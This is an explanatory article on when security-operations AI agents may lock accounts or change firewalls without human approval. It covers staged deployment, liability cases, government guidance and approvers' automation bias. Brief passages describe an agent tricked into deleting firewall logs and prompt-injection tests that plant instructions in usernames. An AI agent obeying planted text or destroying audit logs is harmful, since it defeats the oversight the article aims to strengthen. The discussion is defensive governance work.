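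Emergency procedures cover changes that can't wait for a weekly meeting. Typically, an engineer phones a manager who can approve the change, makes it, and writes it up afterwards for review. This shortens the wait for approval but doesn't remove it. A company whose approvals take 40 minutes at night might cut that to five by letting the analyst on duty approve changes. That would provide much of the benefit of automation against an attacker who takes 29 minutes to move beyond the first compromised machine.

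Treating an agent's actions as emergency changes, which people review only afterwards, works when emergencies are rare. With 20 a week, reviewers may start signing off without looking, and a company would do better to define a standard change with strict limits.

Change control records who approved each change, but it doesn't ensure that the approvers were right, as the Optus firewall upgrade showed. A CISO who keeps the approval step may be doing it more to protect herself from blame than to protect the network.

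### The cases against Joe Sullivan and Tim Brown

CISOs who worry about personal liability often cite two US cases. Neither concerned an automated response.

Joe Sullivan was chief security officer of Uber from 2015 to 2017. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating Uber's data security after a 2014 breach. In October 2016, during that investigation, hackers broke in again and downloaded the names and driver's licence numbers of some 600,000 people. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes what followed in its opinion, reprinted in *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025). Nobody at Uber told the FTC. Sullivan and a group of colleagues had the hackers sign an agreement that recast the hack as research, and Uber paid them $100,000. Sullivan also approved statements to the FTC that Uber's stored data was encrypted,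 although the hackers had taken unencrypted data.

A jury convicted Joe Sullivan of obstructing justice and of misprision of a felony (concealing a serious crime). A judge sentenced him to three years' probation in 2023, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) for 29 June shows the court declined to hear his appeal, so the conviction stands.

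In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the software company SolarWinds and its CISO, Tim Brown, after a major cyberattack. It accused them of defrauding investors by not warning them about poor security practices, according to The Record's *SEC voluntarily dismisses SolarWinds lawsuit*. This was the SEC's first formal action against a CISO, according to Alston Privacy (2025). A judge dismissed part of the case, and the two sides had announced a pending settlement when the SEC dropped the rest on 20 November 2025. The SEC can't bring the same charges again, but it wrote in *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) that its decision "does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position on any other case".

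These cases give a CISO little reason to fear prosecution just because an automated system made a mistake. The closest parallel would be telling investors or a regulator that a person approves every lockout when software is acting alone, or hiding an outage that the software caused. Defender's automatic lockouts are on by default, so a CISO could wrongly claim that a person approves them all without realizing it. She should check the settings before she signs anything.

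The SolarWinds case may also have made security leaders less willing to record problems. They feared that the SEC would use candid internal risk assessments against the people who wrote them, according to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*. A CISO with that fear might avoid keeping a list of the accounts her system locked by mistake. Without that list, she can't determine whether the system is good enough to act without approval, or show others that it is.

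### What government agencies advise

The most direct official advice on AI agents is non-binding guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre published on 1 May 2026 with CISA and the NSA in the United States and the national cyber-security centres of the UK, Canada and New Zealand. NIST isn't a co-author, but the guidance refers readers to its frameworks for managing AI risk and restricting access to networks.

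Under the guidance, agents should not carry out high-impact actions until a person approves them, and the people who design or run the system, never the agent, should decide which actions those are. Its examples include system resets, deleting critical records and network egress (traffic leaving the network). A firewall rule that opens an outgoing connection would presumably count. Account lockouts aren't on the list, so each organisation has to classify them by impact, likelihood and reversibility. By those criteria, an agent could end the finance manager's sessions without approval but would need approval to disable the payment service's account.

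Elsewhere the guidance goes further and tells organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The more sensible reading is that agents should act alone only when the risk is low. Read literally, the sentence would stop an agent from disabling an important account even with approval, which would make the advice on approving high-impact actions pointless.

The guidance mainly concerns agents built on large language models, so Defender's attack disruption seems to fall largely outside it. A CISO could therefore follow the guidance by requiring approval for an agent's lockouts, yet still let Defender lock accounts on the same network without approval. An agent is less predictable than Defender, but a lockout by either one would cut off the finance manager's email.

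The agencies also recommend that an agent stop and ask a person when it is uncertain. This is safe for an agent that pays invoices, because payment can wait. During an attack, stopping leaves the intruder in the account, and under the break-even rule, locking an ordinary employee's account can be the better choice even when the system is unsure. The guidance details the dangers of a wrong action but doesn't compare them with the dangers of waiting.

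**Least privilege** means giving an agent only the access its task requires. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners add that an agent should get temporary credentials for powerful actions and should never be able to change its own permissions. In their example, an update agent can write to almost any file. A malicious employee asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs because nothing prevents it.

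For that reason, they want the logs kept where agents can't alter them, and they want a person to approve any request to delete them. The logs should record which tools an agent used, what information it retrieved and what it decided. Even complete logs may not settle who was responsible for a wrong lockout. If an attacker tricks a trusted agent, the log shows an ordinary action by that agent. An investigator may also be unable to reproduce the mistake, because an agent can act differently when given the same prompt again.

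### Accountability for acting too slowly

White argues that CISOs also answer for inaction. He says failing to adopt and govern AI "doesn't preserve safety, it increases exposure", because attackers already move at machine speed. Torq profits when CISOs believe this, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has said something similar. It wrote that attackers are using AI to move faster and that "Defenders must do the same", as quoted in ITPro's *Three quarters of firms have halted AI projects over safety and security*.

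The principle is sound, since L is a real cost and somebody should answer for it. But the same UK centre helped write the guidance that tells organisations to keep a person in charge of high-impact actions. The two positions are compatible if defenders use AI mainly to investigate faster. An agent that gathers the evidence in two minutes instead of an hour saves 58 minutes of investigation, even if a person then takes five minutes to approve the lockout. White's argument therefore supports using AI more strongly than it supports removing approval.

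CISOs probably face less blame for delay than for a wrong lockout, because the harm from delay is harder to trace. Neither Sullivan nor Brown faced charges for responding too slowly.

An organisation can correct some of this imbalance by recording decisions not to automate. White describes a similar practice from his time in retail, where he sometimes accepted a weaker control to avoid delaying a launch during peak trading. He made the risk explicit, added monitoring and set a deadline for fixing it. A CISO who keeps the approval step for account lockouts could write down how long approvals take at night, what an intruder could do in that time, and when she will reconsider. If an intruder empties an account while a lockout request awaits approval, the board can judge whether her decision was reasonable given what she knew.

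## Staged deployment: from recommendation to action without approval

A CISO who keeps the approval step has to decide what would persuade her to drop it. A common answer is a track record. Eric Capuano, who directs security operations at Black Hills Information Security, says in Global Security Mag's *Pacing AI innovation?* that he wants human approval for anything an agent writes, deletes or changes on live systems "until you have enough history to justify removing it". An organisation can build that history through staged deployment, by giving the system a little authority, checking the results, and extending that authority only if the results are good enough.

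| Stage | What the system does | Evidence it yields | Reason for distrust it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past incidents | Judges old cases from their records | Errors on cases with a known outcome | It may give wrong answers on the organisation's own data |
| Shadow mode | Watches live events and records what it would have done | How many innocent users it would lock out in a normal week | It may raise too many false alarms |
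| Recommendation | Proposes actions, which analysts carry out | Why analysts reject some of them | It may lack business context or reason badly |
| Action after approval | Carries out each action once a person agrees | Whether it hits the right target, and whether staff can undo the action | It may bungle a sound decision |
| Action within limits | Acts alone on a few kinds of target, up to a cap | What mistakes cost and what speed saves | One fault may cause a large outage |
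| Wider limits | Acts alone on more targets | How often rarer errors occur | The earlier record may have been luck |

Staff can replay several hundred old cases in a day, but they should cut off each file at the first alert to hide the answer. If the finance manager's file includes an analyst's note that she was abroad, the agent can copy the verdict instead of working it out. Some logs that the agent would have looked up may have been deleted since the original case, so replay tests an agent's judgement better than its ability to investigate.

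Shadow mode tests the system on live events, including this month's travel and software changes, which is why Microsoft runs its detectors this way before release. Staff still have to find out which of the proposed lockouts would have hit innocent users. If the system proposes 20 lockouts a week, they can phone four people each working day and ask what they were doing. If they only compare the system's decisions with the analysts' decisions, they will count any mistake the two share as a success. Analysts also cut some cases short, so if one ends a thief's sessions at minute 5, nobody learns whether the system would have acted at minute 8.

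At the recommendation stage, analysts' reasons for rejecting proposals are more useful than the number of rejections. An analyst who rejects a proposal with the note "payment run today" has supplied a fact missing from the logs, and the company can then add payment dates to the records the agent checks.

Zeltser's *Security Autonomy Matrix* calls the next step, from Advisory to Supervised, the biggest jump in what the AI does, because it starts performing actions itself. It can now carry out a correct decision incorrectly. For example, it might disable the wrong account when two employees have the same name, or put a sensible block in the wrong place among the firewall's rules. AAA Washington began at this stage.

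A company can learn how much damage faster action prevents only by letting the AI act without approval. It could measure this by having the AI act at once on a random half of the eligible cases and sending the other half for approval. If thieves do no more damage in the second group than in the first, L is small and there is little reason to remove the approval step. The comparison may take a long time because only real attacks count.

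### How long each stage should last

Some published schemes set a minimum number of weeks an agent must spend at a level before promotion. *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, names its levels after jobs. An agent spends at least two weeks as an Intern, which only observes, then at least four as a Junior, which needs approval for every action, and at least eight as a Senior, which acts and tells people afterwards. A Junior needs an acceptance rate above 95% for promotion. The requirements for promotion from Senior to Principal, the level with the most freedom, include eight weeks without a critical incident.

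Eight weeks without a critical incident is a weaker test than it sounds, because by the rule of three it is compatible with an average of one every 19 days. A company with 20 suspected accounts a week would get only 80 recommendations from the four weeks as a Junior.

*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, scores an agent on its last 50 actions. Even 50 actions without a mistake would show only that the error rate is probably below about 6%. AWS, which sells the components of this design, has better rules for using the score. An agent gains authority only if it stays above the threshold for the whole window, but it loses authority immediately if its safety score falls below a floor. Good results elsewhere can't make up for poor safety, whereas in Mohsin and colleagues' formula trust can cancel risk.

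Aaron Bugal, a field CISO at the security company Sophos, recommends that people review completed investigations to check whether the system classified alerts correctly and took suitable action. According to PCQuest's *Agentic AI in cybersecurity*, which interviewed him, the first 90 to 180 days of this review are especially important. A system that locks 20 accounts a week would produce about 260 lockouts in 90 days and 510 in 180. If all of them were correct, the error rate would probably be below 1.2% after 90 days and below 0.6% after 180. A service account that comes under suspicion twice a year would provide about one case to review in 180 days.

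Slankamenac told IT-Online that leaders should decide which processes can tolerate an agent acting immediately, accepting that perhaps one or two percent of its actions will be false positives that someone has to reverse by hand. Under the break-even rule, a 2% error rate is acceptable if a wrong action costs up to 49 times as much as waiting, and a 1% rate if it costs up to 99 times as much. With the invented costs used earlier, a limit of one or two percent is much stricter than necessary for an ordinary employee's account but 10 to 20 times too high for a bank's main firewall.

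He wouldn't apply it to the bank's firewall, because his main principle is to match authority to consequences. Gathering evidence or isolating one device needs little or no approval. The AI has less authority over actions that are harder to reverse or affect more of the organisation, and some actions are off limits. Bugal's review period and Slankamenac's tolerance work well together for ordinary accounts, provided staff check every action and don't just count reversals.

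### A ladder for accounts

The numbers in this ladder are illustrative. They suit a company with about 20 suspected takeovers of ordinary accounts a week.

| | End a user's sessions | Disable an ordinary user for two hours | Disable a service account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry criteria | Four weeks in shadow mode, with at most 8 of 80 proposals wrong | 300 approved lockouts without an error, or 470 with one | The owner has listed what depends on the account, and the system has made 33 correct decisions on similar accounts, including in staged attacks |
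| Cap | 20 an hour | 5 an hour | 1 an hour, and never two that support the same service |
| Rollback test | A test user signs in again within five minutes, day or night | The help desk restores a test account within 15 minutes at 3 a.m., and the timer works with the agent switched off | Engineers disable the account in a maintenance window, restore it and rerun the missed jobs |
| Conditions for demotion | More than 10% wrong in a month, or the cap reached without a real attack | Three wrong in a block of 100, or one that lasts more than two hours | One wrong lockout |

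On each step, the system first acts with approval, then alone within the cap. Demotion puts the approval step back.

An AI can end sessions without approval even if it makes many errors, because an innocent user only has to sign in again. The break-even rule would allow an error rate far above 10%, but people who have to sign in repeatedly may start approving sign-in requests without reading them, including an attacker's.

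Bugal describes another mild precaution, stopping a user from opening new sessions while analysts investigate. If the finance manager is abroad, she can keep working in her current session, but so can a thief who has already signed in. Ending existing sessions interrupts the thief, who may get back in with the password. Doing both comes close to disabling the account.

The two-hour limit protects an innocent employee if nobody notices the mistake. A lockout at 3:04 a.m. would end at 5:04, in time for the finance manager's payment deadline at seven. However, a thief would also regain access at 5:04, so the system has to page an analyst, who can release the account or extend the lockout. If night-time approvals take up to 40 minutes, two hours should give the analyst enough time. The company might have to build the timer itself, and should run it separately from the agent so that it still works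 if the agent fails.

The number of errors that triggers demotion has to depend on how many actions the AI takes. In one of Zeltser's sample entries, which uses invented values, two false isolations of devices in a quarter return the AI to Supervised. If the same limit applied to 260 lockouts a quarter, a system that is wrong 1% of the time would reach it in about 73% of quarters. Under the rule of three errors in 100 lockouts, that system would fail in about 8% of blocks of 100, and one that is wrong 5% of the time would fail in about 88%. These percentages assume independent errors. If one cause produces three errors together, the company should still suspend the system while it investigates.

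Service accounts are much harder to move through the stages. They come under suspicion so rarely that most of the 33 cases would have to come from staged attacks on a test copy. A milder action might make those staged attacks unnecessary. Since a service account usually signs in from the same few servers, the system could block sign-ins only from machines the account has never used. A mistake would then rarely stop payroll, but an intruder already on one of the usual servers would keep access.

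Administrator and emergency accounts are excluded from all three steps. The company can enforce this by not giving the AI system the more powerful role that Microsoft requires for disabling administrators. Any attempt to act on an excluded account should suspend the AI system. If an administrator's account is suspected of being taken over, someone who can approve a lockout within minutes should be paged.

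### A ladder for firewalls

An anonymous chief product officer on a Gartner discussion forum recommends starting with repeatable tasks, such as blocking known malicious indicators of attack. This is a sensible first step for firewalls if every block expires.

| | Block a known malicious address for an hour | Block traffic inside one network segment for an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Entry criteria | 300 blocks in shadow mode, none of which would have cut off a customer, a supplier or an essential service | Six months of acting alone on the previous step, and 100 approved blocks in this segment without an outage |
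| Cap | 20 an hour | 5 an hour |
| Rollback test | One command removes all the agent's blocks within a minute, and blocks expire with the agent switched off | The same, and test transactions succeed afterwards |
| Conditions for demotion | One block on an essential service, or three wrong blocks in 100 | One outage |

"Known malicious" has to mean a single address on a recent list, because addresses are reassigned and blocking a whole range could stop card payments, as at the shop. Together, the cap and the expiry time limit how many blocks are in force at once. If the agent can add 20 blocks an hour and each lasts an hour, no more than 20 are ever in force, provided that renewing a block counts as adding one.

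A segment is a part of the network, such as one branch office, that firewalls separate from the rest. Blocks inside it can stop an intruder from moving between machines, and a mistake affects only that branch. The company should start with a segment that contains no payment or sign-in servers. Before each block, software such as Batfish can check all the firewall rules against the list of essential connections. Afterwards, the system should automatically run a test transaction, a kind of check that Optus lacked, and remove the block if the transaction fails.

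New permissions should require approval, however well the agent handles blocks. Permissions granted by mistake rarely lead to complaints, so six months without a reported error would be weak evidence that the agent grants them correctly. Editing or reordering firewall rules should also require approval, since either can grant access by mistake.

Rule removal also needs approval, because the harm may take months to appear. Zeltser's sample entry lets the AI switch off rules unused for 90 days, and two quarters without an outage or a wrong deletion would justify letting it also delete rules without approval. Most quarters last 91 or 92 days, so the AI could switch off a rule shortly before a quarter-end job needs it. Two clean quarters also provide little evidence about a rule that the company needs once a year. A company could wait 13 months before switching off a rule and still have an engineer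 approve the deletion.

### Zeltser's decision record

Someone has to write down these limits and answer for them. Zeltser cites the SANS Institute's 2026 AI survey, in which 41% of organisations said they used generative AI for security under a strict policy, while 39% used it informally with no policy. His matrix has one row for each workflow in which the AI's mistakes would be costly or hard to reverse. The first column names the workflow, and the other five record decisions. The row for two-hour lockouts might look like this:

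| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Workflow | Suspected takeover of an ordinary employee's account |
| Autonomy for each class of action | Read: Independent. Write: Conditional, up to five two-hour lockouts an hour |
| Accountable person | The SOC manager, who decides whether to extend, renew or withdraw the authority |
| Gate | The analyst on duty approves a sixth lockout or an extension, and the help desk can release any account |
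| Residual risk and safeguard | An innocent employee may miss a deadline. The system pages an analyst, and the lockout ends after two hours |
| Reevaluation trigger and expiry date | Three wrong lockouts in 100, or a new model version. Expires after six months |

The residual risk is the harm that can still happen with the gate in place. Writing it down lets the SOC manager compare it with what happens. For example, if the company accepted that a wrong lockout might make someone miss a deadline, but a wrong lockout stops payroll, the written entry was wrong.

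The expiry date reopens the decision even if nobody notices a trigger. When a row expires, any authority above Supervised drops to Supervised until the accountable person renews the row based on the AI's recent record. Zeltser intends the inconvenience to push that person into deciding promptly. If a row expires over a holiday weekend, a thief could stay in an account while a request waits for approval, so the company should set the expiry for a weekday. The fallback also covers reading, and an agent can hardly investigate if it needs approval for every log query, so a CISO might reasonably exempt routine queries.

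Zeltser also recommends giving the AI less authority in any workflow where it reads untrusted content, because that content may include planted text. Costly or hard-to-reverse actions should then need approval or have tighter limits. An agent investigating the finance manager's account may read the thief's emails, so this advice applies to most account lockouts. The case for letting the agent act alone therefore depends heavily on the cap and the exclusions.

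The record is useful only if it matches the software's settings. Zeltser suggests checking a sample of rows against the software's current permissions and measuring how long a demotion takes to take effect. A one-day delay may be tolerable if the system can lock only five accounts an hour, but even a one-hour delay could be too long if there is no cap.

### Approvers who agree by habit

Staged deployment for account actions relies on decisions that people approved, which is a problem if they approve nearly everything. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it, could lead them to do this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

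*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

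Approvers like the inexperienced radiologists could let a bad agent pass the Cloud Security Alliance's 95% test. Suppose 20% of an agent's recommendations are wrong, and the approvers accept 80% of the wrong ones and all of the correct ones. They will approve 96% of its recommendations.

The evidence from security is more mixed. Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) reports an experiment in which a language model helped people spot phishing and rank passwords. When matching defences to complex threats, however, they sometimes followed the model's wrong suggestions and their answers were less reliable. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, 57 master's students judged recommendations taken from reports by the Dutch cyber-security centre, and tended to disagree with those labelled as coming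 from AI. Approvers with the same tendency would make a good agent look worse than it is.

Other studies found smaller effects than the one on radiologists. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the predicted chance of following wrong AI advice on an easy identification task was 8.3% for cadets at the US Military Academy and 18.2% for the general public. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that wrong advice overturned a pathologist's correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 7% figure understates the bias because the 560 assessments include cases where the advice was right. Time pressure didn't make these errors more common, but it seemed to make them worse.

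SOC analysts may be less suggestible than the radiologists were. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias when experts did tasks from their own jobs. But analysts also work in conditions that make errors easy to miss. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are juggling several tasks and when they are at the end of a shift. As an agent improves, its approvers' agreement may therefore become weaker evidence that its recommendations are right. Familiarity may build trust, as a Splunk adviser writes in TechRadar's *Trust and judgement*, but it can also make people stop checking.

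A company can measure how often its analysts catch wrong recommendations by planting some in the approval queue. Suppose it plants 40 over several months and analysts reject 30, or 75%. If they also reject 3% of the agent's real recommendations, all with good reason, the agent's true error rate is about 3% divided by 0.75, or 4%. With only 40 planted cases, the catch rate could be anywhere from about 62% to 88%, which puts the error rate between 3.4% and 4.9%, before allowing for chance variation in the 3%.

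The planted cases should resemble the agent's real mistakes, which the company can collect from replay. Software must intercept any approval of a planted case so that nobody gets locked out. Analysts should know that the tests exist but not when they will come. The tests may also keep analysts alert by making errors common enough that checking seems worthwhile.

The approval screen can help too. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews research showing that people rely on AI less blindly if they decide before seeing its recommendation. Explanations can increase over-reliance, though they reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than working it out alone. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses* found in simulated SOC work that the wording of explanations and the frequency of high-confidence alerts affected how much analysts relied on the AI. In the finance manager's case, the screen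 could show the sign-in, the forwarding rule and her calendar, and ask the analyst to choose an action before revealing the agent's choice. This takes longer, so a company might do it for one case in ten.

### Finding out what a mistake costs

Because shadow mode doesn't actually lock accounts, it can show that a system would have locked out an innocent employee but not what would have happened next, such as a call to the help desk.

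Engineers can fill this gap with fault injection, causing a failure on purpose to see its effects. For example, they could disable a volunteer's account at 3 a.m. without warning the help desk, and time how long she takes to get back in. A dozen such drills in different departments would let the company measure C for ordinary accounts instead of guessing it. Engineers can also feed the system 4,000 false sign-ins from abroad in a test environment and check that it stops after five lockouts.

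Running a drill on a test copy of a service account is safer than using the real account, but the copy may lack the forgotten backup job that depends on the real one. A drill on the real account during a planned maintenance window can reveal that job if it runs during the window. Drills will still miss a dependency that appears only at the end of the year, so a successful drill is better evidence of how fast engineers can restore service than of what might break.

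### Rare cases and deliberate attacks

A system can complete every stage of deployment without facing the case its owner fears most, an attacker who tries to get the administrators locked out. Handling more ordinary lockouts won't test this case, so the company has to simulate the attack.

Testers should try to make the system do harm. They could repeat Enriquez's experiment, imitate an intruder on innocent people's accounts, or put instructions to the agent in a username. The Cloud Security Alliance requires adversarial testing only before an agent becomes a Principal, but a Senior already acts without approval, so the tests should come before an agent reaches that level. AWS has a stricter rule that blocks a release if the agent takes a single unauthorised action in any adversarial test.

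The tests are better at finding weaknesses than at measuring risk. If testers fail 50 times, the rule of three doesn't show that attackers will succeed less than 6% of the time, because a real attacker might try something the testers didn't think of. The cap and the exclusions still have to limit the damage from untested attacks.

Neither staged attacks nor a few hundred ordinary cases can replace the 3,000 clean actions that the earlier calculation required for a change to a bank's main firewall. Such changes should still require approval unless engineers can reduce the damage a mistake would do.

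### When the vendor changes the model

Zeltser treats a significant change of model as grounds for reopening the decision. If the company spent another 15 weeks collecting 300 clean lockouts after each change, a product that gets a new model every six months would be in a trial period more than half the time.

Replay can shorten this. Suppose the company runs the old and new versions on the same 3,000 past cases and gets different answers on 12. Staff can concentrate on those 12, since any new mistake the replay can reveal will be among them. A language model can give different answers to the same case, so staff should also run the old version twice to see how often its answers change. They should withhold some cases from the vendor, which might otherwise tune the product to pass.

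AWS reruns its tests after every change to an agent's instructions, settings or tools, and keeps the last stable version available. It also inserts artificial cases with known correct responses into a small share of live work, which can reveal an unannounced change. If the vendor gives notice of changes and lets customers delay them, a company could keep using the old version while it runs the new one in shadow mode for a few weeks. bfilar's *Trust, Then Autonomy* associates the least mature vendors with impressive demonstrations but no comparison between versions. A CISO should be reluctant to let such a vendor's product act without approval, because she couldn't tell whether its past record still applied.

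### Separate records for separate actions

A single score can hide failure on the hardest actions. Suppose an agent closes 1,000 duplicate alerts correctly and makes 20 firewall edits, of which 5 are wrong. It is right 99.5% of the time overall but only 75% of the time on firewall edits. AWS's score has this weakness because it covers an agent's last 50 actions, regardless of type. An agent could gain more freedom by ending 50 sessions, then use that freedom to disable an account for the first time.

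The company should therefore keep a separate record for each combination of action and type of target, such as disabling ordinary users' accounts. Zeltser would also give the agent a separate identity for each workflow, with only the permissions that workflow needs. He would not let the agent choose which identity to use, because it could then use one workflow's permissions in another.

Keeping a separate record for each type of action or account means that each record accumulates cases more slowly than a combined one would. Ending sessions may qualify for action without approval within a month and two-hour lockouts within four months, but the payment service account may never produce enough cases to qualify. For that account, the company would do better to shorten the wait for approval, for example by having someone on call who understands payments and can answer within five minutes.
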